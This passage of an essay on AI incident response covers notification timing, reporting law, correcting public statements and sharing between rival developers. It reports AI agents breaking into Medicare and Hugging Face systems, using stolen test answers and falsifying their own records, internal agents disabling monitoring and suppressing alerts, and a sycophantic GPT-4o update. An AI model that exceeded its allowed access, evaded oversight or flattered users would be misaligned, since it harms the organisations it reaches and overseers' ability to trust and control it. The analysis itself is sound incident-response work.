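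The evidence that this works is limited but encouraging. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. Kwon said this had allowed the company to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, in the week before the hearing. This is a single case, described by the company itself while it was under close scrutiny in Australia, and it mainly shows faster detection. A better test of the new rule would be how quickly OpenAI reports the next case it finds by reviewing old records, which is how the Medicare break-in came to light.

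Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, so it had no Australian case to support this. Its agents have broken into other organisations, and how long Anthropic took to notify them would be better evidence than Orr's statement.

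### Early notice and false alarms

A developer that notifies on partial information will sometimes be wrong. Its agent may never have entered the system, or a human intruder may have done the damage. The affected party then wastes time on a false alarm. Waiting has a cost too, if the intrusion is real. Notifying at once is better when

*q* × *D* × *t* > (1 − *q*) × *F*,

where *q* is the probability that the intrusion is real, *D* is the cost to the affected party of each day without a warning, *t* is the number of days that checking would take, and *F* is the cost of a false notice. Rearranging gives a threshold: notify at once if

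*q* > *F* / (*F* + *D* × *t*).

Suppose a false notice costs the recipient $20,000 in staff time, and each day of not knowing about a real intrusion costs it $5,000. If checking takes 29 days, notifying immediately has the lower expected cost when the probability of a real intrusion is above 20,000 / 165,000, or about 12 per cent. If checking takes two days, that threshold rises to 20,000 / 30,000, or about 67 per cent. A developer that thinks an intrusion is as likely as not should therefore check first if checking takes two days, but notify immediately if it takes 29.

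The daily cost matters just as much. If the agent may still be inside the system, each day might cost $100,000, and the threshold for a two-day check falls to 9 per cent. The developer should then call before checking.

Kwon's rule could therefore allow a brief check when the evidence is weak and the danger seems to be over. The check needs a fixed limit, such as 48 hours, because investigators could otherwise keep finding reasons to wait. Once the limit is reached, the developer calls regardless.

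False notices also make recipients less attentive, as they do inside a company. An agency that has had three false alarms from the same developer may be slow to act on the fourth notice. But most outside organisations will hear from a developer once or twice at most, so this is less of a problem for them than for an on-call responder who gets alerts every week.

A mostly accurate notice with one wrong detail may do more harm than an obviously false one, because people act on it. When Albanese announced the Medicare breach, he named three other government bodies whose websites the agent might have visited. Marles said these contacts appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. But according to the later timeline, the agent had tried to get non-public data from one of the three, the Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare. Marles may have been right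 that it got none, but a failed attempt is not normal use, and the institute's security staff would have wanted to know about it. By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites.

Careful wording prevents some of these errors. OpenAI said that its review "found no evidence" of access to patient records, which is weaker than saying that no access took place. The difference is easy to miss. Cyprus Mail printed the statement under a subheading that reported OpenAI as saying no patient records were accessed. A notice can guard against this by stating what investigators have and have not searched. For example, it could say "We have read the agent's own records but have not seen your server's logs," so that the recipient knows to check those logs next.

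Governments can also speak early without claiming too much. On 27 November, intruders attacked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Three days later, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, and that investigations had continued over the weekend. Because he gave his reasons, the public will understand the basis for his conclusion even if investigators later revise it.

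A developer can reduce the pressure to get everything right in one message by planning several.

| Notice | Timing | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| First call | Within hours, or within two days if the evidence is weak and the danger seems over | Which system; roughly when; whether the agent may still have access; what to do now; whom to ring |
| Updates | On agreed dates, and at once if an earlier statement proves wrong | New facts; corrections; what is still unknown |
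| Full account | After the investigation | The cause; everything the agent read or changed; supporting evidence; repairs |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have made the first call to Services Australia on 13 August. It could have said that an agent had apparently entered the statistics portal on 19 June, that the agency should take the portal offline or restrict it, and that OpenAI did not yet know whether the agent had seen personal data. The 10 September email, which described what the agent had read, would then have been a good update.

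### OpenAI's framework for public disclosure

Telling the public is a separate decision from telling the affected party. On 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published its voluntary framework for reporting misalignment. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri describes the framework as a way to identify when agents act against the company's instructions or goals.

The Medicare breach was apparently not among the six reports that accompanied the framework, since ITPro describes those six as other instances. Leaving it out was sensible because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before, and the Prime Minister's office had not yet heard about it. Publicity could have drawn other intruders to the portal, and ministers would have learned of the breach from a company's website. OpenAI and the agency could have avoided the officials' anxiety about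 a surprise announcement by agreeing on a publication date at the start. The date should allow time for repairs, but the affected party should not be able to postpone it indefinitely to avoid embarrassment.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its safety practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

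No court has tested that claim, and the gap may have an innocent explanation. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, or OpenAI may have told the affected organisations privately while they made repairs, as it had notified more than 100 organisations by October. But outsiders can't check this from the published reports. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by regularly publishing how many incidents it has assessed in total, how many it kept private, and why. Kwon conceded at the hearing that OpenAI had been devising a standard for its own voluntary actions and should have consulted more people about it.

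OpenAI's disclosures have also contributed to legal action against it. On 4 August, two weeks after the company announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, a group of state attorneys general wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it may have broken state and federal law, "based on facts already in the public record", and asked it to preserve all relevant evidence. Bonta's complaint also draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress alerts. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Pusateri's response that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

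Prosecutors would find it hard to ignore what a company publishes about itself, and they would have less information about a rival that published nothing. This gives companies a reason not to disclose incidents. A legal duty to report would reduce the disadvantage of disclosing by requiring every developer to disclose the same kinds of event.

### Why the law may not have required a report

Three American states have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents", a term all three define identically. The laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315. The Hugging Face breach arguably fell outside the definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary by Arnold and Llerena (2026)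 for the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation.

The definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody. That leaves the fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its own developer. An incident must meet all three of its conditions.

| Condition | Reason to think the breach met it | Reason to doubt it |
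|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents got round their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every means available, and deception by an AI agent is hard to define |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company | The agents were taking a hacking test at the time |
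| The incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a complex attack without human direction | The financial harm was limited, and the path from this event to mass casualties is long |

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research later found that agents had falsified some of their own records, which makes the first condition easier to satisfy. But those small tests do little to settle the third condition, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. Their conclusion that the law was unclear still looks right.

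They also point out that the duty to report under these laws is circular, because it depends on the developer already having the kind of information that a report is supposed to give the authorities. A developer may have to investigate for weeks to learn whether a model deceived it or whether an event points to a catastrophic risk. Even when the duty applies, the developer has to provide little more than the date and a brief summary.

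The Medicare breach seems even further from the definition. Nobody was hurt, any deception involved a government website rather than OpenAI, and the agent took aggregate statistics. Laws on personal data would not obviously have helped either, since OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read any. Even a report to a Californian agency would not by itself have alerted the Australian government to the vulnerability in its portal.

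European rules are somewhat broader because the EU's code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets European authorities share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. American officials might therefore learn about an American company's incident from their European counterparts.

Other laws can fill part of the gap after the event, though Bonta's November lawsuit came too late to help an agency that needed a warning in August. The suit relies on California's rules against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on SB 53. Bonta seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation of the unfair-competition law. If a court treated each of the roughly 53 allegedly undisclosed incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $265,000, about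 half of what OpenAI says its review costs per day. A court could count violations quite differently. Bonta also wants orders to stop the alleged practices and surrender any profits from them, which would matter far more than the penalties.

### What a better duty would require

Arnold and Llerena would make developers report more kinds of event but keep most reports simple. More demanding reports would still be limited to narrower categories. Developers would have to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm has followed, as well as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological capability, and failures of their safeguards. Arnold and Llerena also want the laws to cover internal-only models, which may be more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards. An agency with the power to adjust the rules could stop requiring reports on types of event that experts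 have come to understand.

The Frontier Model Forum's worry about too many small reports applies here, but a simple report takes little effort to write, and Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some of them. Agencies may face the larger burden. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that governments would need expert staff and probably outside auditors, and warn that reports are of little use if they stay in a state agency with no power to act. They criticise some state laws for restricting the sharing of companies' reports about their internal models.

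They suggest sending a simple notice first if a full report would interfere with containment, and a thorough report once the incident is over. They think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have relaxed deadlines. That is reasonable for notifying a regulator that wants to learn about a new kind of risk, but it would be a mistake for notifying affected parties. Hugging Face had to change its credentials that week, while a regulator could have studied the agents' behaviour a month later with little loss. A good law would therefore set separate deadlines, with a short one for telling the affected party.

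Australia's government plans AI legislation for 2027, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to Australian AI inquiry days after Medicare breach*, and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and Kwon said it would set "clear expectations". Companies that already disclose incidents have an interest in making their competitors do the same, but that does not make the idea worse. In Britain, Burnham wants quick reporting of incidents to be part of an international agreement he hopes to reach when the UK leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

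The drafters will have to decide when the notification period starts. If the law gave a developer 72 hours from confirming an intrusion, OpenAI could have spent its 29 days validating the Medicare breach, confirmed it on 9 September, emailed the next morning and met the deadline. If the 72 hours ran instead from when an employee had good reason to suspect an intrusion, OpenAI would have had to make contact by 15 August. The second rule would produce more mistaken notices, so the law should also protect a developer that reports in good faith and promptly corrects its errors.

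## Conflicting advice and public statements

On the first day of an incident, a developer may have to warn another company, answer reporters and direct its own engineers before its experts agree on what happened. Its internal advisers may recommend opposite actions, it may tell outsiders something its own staff know to be wrong, or several authorities may give the public different instructions. A commander can settle a disagreement among advisers by making a decision, but a false statement has to be corrected. When a company and two governments disagree, there may be nobody with authority over all of them.

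### Testers against metrics at OpenAI

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

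Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, and the small group seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it.

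OpenAI relied on the quantitative results and launched the new version. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since described the launch as "the wrong call".

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the testers' concerns. But the decision was harder than it looks now. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that odd models are common during development, that it is hard to identify what is wrong with one, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. Companies would also seldom release a model if any tester's unease could block it.

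The A/B test deserved little weight here, however, because a model that flatters people will probably do well when people rate it. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of updates have a serious fault of this kind. Faulty updates do well with users 90 per cent of the time and sound ones 80 per cent. Testers feel uneasy about half of the faulty updates and a tenth of the sound ones. If the testers' and users' reactions are otherwise independent, the odds of a fault when users are pleased and testers are uneasy are

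(5/95) × (0.9/0.8) × (0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.30,

or a probability of about 23 per cent. Without the A/B test, the probability would be about 21 per cent. The favourable result makes a fault slightly more likely, since faulty updates please users more often than sound ones do. Anyone weighing conflicting advice should therefore ask how probable each piece of evidence would be if the feared problem were real.

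OpenAI has promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. That corrects the mistake it made in April, but OpenAI has not said how many testers have to object or how strongly.

### Hearing dissent and giving one instruction

A product launch can usually wait a week while people argue, but in the invented incident the commander has to decide at 06:00 whether to stop every run of the model. Suppose the alignment researcher wants him to stop them and the head of the research team objects.

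He should first find out what they disagree about. If it is a matter of fact, such as whether the other runs can reach the internet, an engineer may be able to check in five minutes. If they agree on the facts but put a different value on a week of lost work, more investigation will not help. He gives them until 06:10 and asks each for a recommendation and for the evidence that would change their mind. Then he gives a single instruction, to stop every run, and enters the objection in the shared incident record:

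*Head of research disagrees. He thinks the traffic in the other runs comes from a routine software update, and expects the settings files to show this. Review when an engineer has read the files, or at noon.*

Until then everyone follows the instruction, including the head of research. He can bring new evidence to the commander at any time but cannot quietly restart his own run. Because his objection includes a prediction, the team can check it instead of repeating the argument. In a later debrief, the team can also use the record of objections to compare what people said with what turned out to be true. The main drawback of keeping a record is that nervous staff may file objections to everything to protect themselves, so the commander should limit each objection to two or three sentences.

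The robotaxi company Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, had a disagreement of this kind on 3 October 2023, the day after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a street. Safety and engineering staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify doing so, given the cars' overall safety record. Twenty-four days later, after California suspended the company's permit, Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere and then recalled the driving software in 950 vehicles. The two executives might have been right given what they knew that day, but Cruise also ended its crisis team's meetings that evening, which left no obvious occasion to reconsider the decision.

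### What Cruise knew and what it told people

Cruise's larger failure was in what it told outsiders. Cruise no longer operates as a company, but few cases are as well documented. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, and Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with a California regulator. The firm worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators.

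At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Early news reports blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved them wrong, and correcting them became the main task of an online "war room" that more than 200 employees joined that night and the next day. At 12:16 a.m., communications staff who did not yet know about the dragging drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact.

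A contractor at the scene had already taken photographs that showed how far the car had moved. The car's full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28, after it had finished uploading the rest of the car's data. At 3:45 a.m. Matthew Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked out from other data that the car had probably moved with the pedestrian beneath it. He posted this in the war room's channel, which then had 77 members. The crisis team discussed it at 6:00 in a meeting of more than 100 people, and the senior leaders discussed it at 6:45.

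Cruise's leaders considered amending the company's public statement but decided against it. One person recalled the reasoning as "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Communications staff kept giving reporters the line about the complete stop well into the afternoon, and CNBC, ABC News and Engadget published versions of it. Cruise did not drop the line until 13 October, when a lawyer read it and wrote, "I don't think we can say this."

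Officials heard different things depending on which meeting they attended.

| Audience on 3 October | Time | What they learned about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | Morning and afternoon | Nothing. They saw a clip that ended before it |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | 10:30 a.m. | Nothing in the meeting, where the video kept failing. Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. |
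| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | 11:30 a.m. | Nothing that its officials noticed. Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | About 12:30 p.m. | Nothing in a phone call. Cruise sent the full video on 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | 3:30 p.m. | The full video played properly, and staff confirmed the dragging when asked |

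Cruise's and the DMV's accounts still conflict on which video the department saw. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full version, perhaps with interruptions, but a forensic check of Wood's computer could not prove it. The firm thought the dispute did not matter, because Cruise's staff should have described the dragging to the regulators in words.

### How the work was divided

More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the first of these meetings, but nobody was responsible for making sure each outside audience knew about it too. At OpenAI, by contrast, the problem seems to have been that the company lost its early warnings about the message board.

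Government affairs staff arranged the briefings, and a different group attended each one. Two of the four employees who met the city's departments had never seen the full video, and one described watching the car start to move again as a "jolt of lightning". Wood attended all the meetings where Cruise showed the video. The plan was for him to play it, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Before the NHTSA meeting, the deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". Her colleagues prepared an answer in case the regulators asked about it, but the regulators could not see that part of the video, so they did not ask.

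The legal department left the written crash reports to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. He sent his first draft to two lawyers who did know and to the communications director, but nobody discussed adding the dragging to the report. A week later, while preparing the next report, he asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, particularly about the pedestrian's condition. One replied, "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had heard nothing about her condition. The paralegal thought the reply covered the whole incident and told the federal government that there were no updates.

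Communications staff followed a different standard from the lawyers. The vice president in charge of communications wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Even if that is legally correct, it does not excuse continuing to give reporters a false statement. Quinn Emanuel concluded that there was "no captain of the ship", meaning that no one was in charge of the response.

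### Penalties and the end of Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, citing both the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it. In December, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered the company to explain why it should not face sanctions for incomplete information and misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000 but eventually paid $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld information. According to SFist (2024), Cruise also paid the pedestrian $8 million, and the state regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation.

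The federal penalties were larger. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports and required a plan to improve them. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, announced a further $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms within three years. The state and federal fines totaled about $2.1 million, probably much less than Cruise lost by being unable to run its service.

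In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's staff set out to mislead regulators. That November, Cruise admitted to a crime defined by an intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. A company may accept such a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission is weaker evidence than a verdict. But the January finding came from a firm that Cruise and GM had hired, and its review was still under way. Other developers should assume that prosecutors may find intent even if the company's own lawyers attribute the same conduct to poor coordination.

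GM stopped funding Cruise in December 2024, and SiliconANGLE's *General Motors ends Cruise robotaxi business in strategic industry exit* (2024) reported that Cruise would effectively cease to exist as a standalone company. GM's stated reasons, quoted by KQED, were the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. The misleading statements therefore cannot fully explain GM's decision, although losing its California permit probably made it harder for Cruise to compete.

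Most AI developers have less to fear from regulators than Cruise did. Cruise needed permits to operate, and a federal rule explicitly required it to report what happened before, during and after a crash. A developer testing an internal-only model may face neither requirement. But it still depends on the trust of the companies and governments it has to call, and a misleading first statement makes them less likely to trust what it tells them next.

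### Evacuation advice at Three Mile Island

The public can receive contradictory instructions even if every organisation is honest. On 28 March 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Its report describes a confused morning two days into the accident.

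A helicopter crew had measured radiation of 1,200 millirem an hour directly above the plant. By coincidence, staff at the headquarters of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), near Washington, had just calculated the same figure for people on the ground, and they took the reading as confirmation. An NRC official phoned Pennsylvania's emergency agency to recommend evacuating everyone within 10 miles, and a county official warned on the radio that an evacuation might be coming. The state's radiation experts saw no need for one. Governor Dick Thornburgh called the NRC's chairman, who agreed with the experts. Thornburgh advised people near the plant to stay indoors. Around midday he advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, but far more people than that left.

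Nobody in this chain lied, and the reading was accurate. But the people who acted on the reading did not know where the crew had taken it, and the official who recommended an evacuation was not speaking for his chairman.

That afternoon Harold Denton, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, arrived at the plant on Carter's orders. He became the only federal spokesman on the condition of the reactor, while Thornburgh continued to decide what residents should do. This reduced the confusion but did not end it. On Saturday evening, a news agency quoted an unnamed NRC source who said that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode within two days. Denton told reporters that there was no immediate danger, but NRC experts were divided, and some in Washington were seriously worried. The engineers at the plant were right that there was no immediate danger, because the bubble contained too little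 oxygen to explode. If they had been wrong, a single trusted spokesman would have reassured people who should have left.

The comparison with AI has limits. A reactor stays in one place, people living nearby can stay or go, and a president could choose who spoke for a federal agency. OpenAI's agents entered systems in several countries, and nobody can appoint one person to speak for OpenAI, Hugging Face and the Australian government. Unnecessary advice to change passwords also does much less harm than unnecessary advice to leave home.

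AI developers can still divide the work as Denton and Thornburgh did. After the Medicare breach, for example, OpenAI was best placed to explain what its agent had done, and the Australian government was best placed to tell Australians whether they needed to act. If OpenAI had also advised Australian patients, it might have contradicted officials who knew which data the portal held.

### Keeping one shared incident record

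A shared incident record helps prevent all of these conflicts if each entry shows how reliable it is. Each entry needs a time, a source, a confidence level and an owner. Naming the source would have shown the NRC's staff that the crew had taken the reading above the plant. The confidence level lets a commander act on a suspicion without anyone later repeating it as fact. The owner must update the entry when something changes. Part of the record from the afternoon of the invented incident might look like this.

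| Time | Entry | Source | Confidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:20 | No sign that the agent read patient data | The agent's own logs, partly searched | Low | Security lead |
| 16:00 | The agent opened a file listing about 1,400 patients' names. Replaces the 09:20 entry | A copy of the file, which a security engineer opened | High | Security engineer |
| 16:00 | The agent may have sent the file elsewhere | Nobody has checked yet | Unknown | Network engineer, by 18:00 |

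Everything the developer tells anyone should come from the current entries, although different people need different parts of them. The commander sends the engineers this message:

*The agent opened a file of patients' names on the dental firm's server. Find out by 18:00 whether it copied the file anywhere else. Do not open the file or delete anything the agent stored.*

The engineer who calls the affected firm leaves out the internal tasks and adds what the firm can do:

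*Our agent opened a file listing about 1,400 of your patients. This changes what we told you this morning. We do not yet know whether it sent the file anywhere. Please save your server's logs from last night and restrict access to that folder. We will call again at 18:30, or sooner if we learn more.*

The public statement can wait until the firm has heard the news, but not much longer, because the journalist has had the wrong information since the morning:

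*This morning we said we had found no evidence that our AI agent read patient data. We have since found that it opened a file of patients' names at the company affected. We have told the company and are checking whether the file went any further.*

The public version leaves out the number of names, which the firm may want to confirm first, and the folder's name, which could help another intruder. A message may omit details, but it must not lead readers to believe something the record contradicts. Cruise's video clip broke this rule even though all the footage was genuine.

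The record should also list which statements rely on each entry. When the 16:00 entry replaces the earlier one, the communications lead can then see that the reply to the journalist is out of date. At Cruise, photographs were in one database, Wood's finding was in a chat channel and the talking points were in separate documents, so an engineer could post a new finding without anyone updating the talking points.

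A shared record would probably have prevented the paralegal's mistake. It would also have helped the chief legal officer, who says he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. It would not have stopped the leaders who knew that the line about a complete stop was wrong and chose not to correct it. To prevent that, a developer needs a rule that staff must withdraw any statement that a confirmed entry in the record contradicts, and no executive should be able to waive the rule to avoid another day of bad news.

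Nobody would trust an incident record that 200 people could edit, so only an entry's owner should be able to change that entry, while anyone may add a comment or a new finding. In a large incident, one person should do nothing but keep the record accurate, which is easier to justify than having a dozen people ask the engineers the same question.

### Changing a public statement

Cruise's leaders feared that editing the statement would damage their credibility. It probably would have, for a day or so, but leaving it unedited did more damage. On 5 October a Forbes reporter, who had heard about the dragging from a local politician, asked Cruise about it. Cruise chose not to respond, and Forbes published the politician's version the next day.

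OpenAI handled its sycophantic update better. It published a short statement within days and a much fuller one on 2 May 2025, which referred back to the first and explained why the company had overruled its testers. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, two employees had also offered explanations. Aidan McLaughlin wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message (the standing instructions a model receives) that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang told Reddit users that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback. Both explanations could be true, but someone who read only McLaughlin's post might have thought new instructions would solve a problem that OpenAI mainly attributes to training.

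The public accounts of the Hugging Face incident also changed. Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July 2026 was accurate but became incomplete five days later, when OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible, so it needs an update. The early coverage suggesting that OpenAI had cut off the agents' message board on purpose needs a correction, because anyone who reads only that coverage will think that OpenAI understood the danger sooner than it did.

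Either kind of change should carry a date and appear at the top of the original statement, where people who follow an old link will see it. A correction should repeat the wrong claim, give the right one and explain what new evidence prompted the change. The developer should also send the correction directly to everyone who received the original, starting with anyone who may have acted on it. Silently replacing the old text would make the page accurate but leave those people misinformed.

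A company that finds a mistake in one report or notice should also check its others. As part of its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise confirmed that it had reviewed all its earlier crash reports. It found four more that lacked necessary details and amended them. Similarly, an AI developer that discovers it wrongly told one affected party that no data was taken should recheck every other notice based on the same kind of search.

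### Should only one person speak?

Companies often respond to such confusion by letting only one person speak for them. The usual objection, which Cruise's case supports, is that this silences the people who understand the problem and makes bad news easier to hide.

A single approved script keeps a company's statements consistent, but it also repeats any mistake to every audience. Suppose five employees each brief a different audience, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of mentioning a crucial fact. All five audiences hear it only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). If the employees instead share a script that has a 90 per cent chance of including the fact, all five audiences hear it 90 per cent of the time, but nobody hears it the other 10 per cent. With independent speakers, the chance that nobody hears it is one in 100,000.

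The truth came out because Cruise's briefings were inconsistent. City officials saw the full video and asked about it, and the DMV later wrote that it had learned of the car's second movement from another government agency. If the video had failed in every meeting, the regulators might have taken longer to find out. Cruise did have central control over its dealings with the press. Vogt reportedly insisted that "nothing would be shared or done" with the media without his approval, but the false account persisted for ten days.

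Denton's example shows when one spokesperson works well. He understood reactors, was at the plant, and had the engineers he relied on beside him. A communications officer reading from a script has none of these advantages. When McLaughlin and Jang answered questions about the sycophantic update, users got technical detail from people who had worked on the model. A single official spokesperson might not have offered that detail.

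A better rule for an AI developer is to keep one record of confirmed facts and let several people speak from it. The incident commander approves what goes into the record. One person coordinates who talks to whom and keeps a list of what each audience has been told, which nobody at Cruise seems to have done. Engineers and researchers can then answer questions in their own field, as long as they keep to the record and label their opinions. If experts inside the company disagree about something that affects outsiders, such as whether an agent may still have access to a server, the spokesperson should tell the affected party about the disagreement instead of giving only the more comforting view.

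Two protections would answer most of the remaining objection. Staff should be able to refuse to say approved wording they think is false, and the commander should have to give them a written answer. Whoever briefs an affected party or a regulator should begin with the worst confirmed fact, whether or not anyone asks. At Cruise, that would have taken one sentence at the start of each meeting, and the people being briefed would have heard the fact even when the video didn't work.

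## Sharing incident information between competing companies

An affected party or a regulator has some claim to hear the worst confirmed fact about an incident. A rival developer may have more use for that fact than anyone else, even though it has no claim to hear it. It trains similar models, runs similar tests and often relies on the same software, so its own agents could be close to causing a similar incident.

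### What a rival can use

Some incident information is useful only briefly. An indicator of an attack, such as a network address or account name that an intruding agent used, lets another developer search its logs within minutes, but the agent may use a different address the next day. Information about a flaw in a shared tool stays useful until someone fixes the flaw. OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in JFrog's software, and any other developer running the same version had the same weaknesses. A flaw in a test environment that one contractor supplies to several developers can likewise affect all of them.

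A failure pattern, which describes how a model misbehaved and in what circumstances, stays useful longest. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that when a model uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue and no signature to search for. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary.

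Patterns are also hard to see from inside one company. A LessWrong post, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, argues that spotting failures common to several developers requires shared definitions and agreements to exchange data. If six developers each see the same odd behaviour once a year, each can explain away its one case, but their combined data would show six cases a year.

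The developer in the invented incident could send its competitors a warning like this:

*An agent whose programming task needed a missing file went looking for it outside its permitted network and entered another company's server. Check your tasks for missing files, and check for outside traffic from runs that should have none.*

The warning leaves out the victim's name, the model and how the company trained it. The company's lawyers may still object, because it is an admission that the network controls failed. A fuller version might reveal that an unreleased model can do things competitors thought were a year away. It could also become evidence in a lawsuit, since legal privilege would not cover a note to a rival. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

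### Why silence is tempting

A simple game shows how these fears affect the decision. Suppose two companies each have an incident to report, and each must decide whether to tell the other without knowing what the other will do. Telling lowers a company's own payoff by 3, because of staff time, embarrassment and legal risk, and raises the other company's payoff by 5.

| | B shares | B stays silent |
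|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
| A stays silent | A gets 5, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B shares, A gets 5 by staying silent and 2 by sharing. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and loses 3 by sharing. A therefore does better by staying silent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both stay silent and get 0, although each would get 2 if both shared.

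Real developers have incidents repeatedly, so a company that keeps quiet today may get no help tomorrow. Let δ be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one. Suppose both companies share until one of them stays silent, after which neither shares again. Continued sharing is then worth

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

A company that stays silent now gets a payoff of 5 once and nothing afterwards. It does at least as well by sharing if 2 / (1 − δ) is at least 5, which requires δ to be at least 0.6.

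More generally, the threshold is the sharing company's loss divided by the other company's gain, here 3/5. If legal protection and careful editing cut the loss from 3 to 1, the threshold falls to 0.2. Reducing this loss may therefore do more good than appealing to the common interest.

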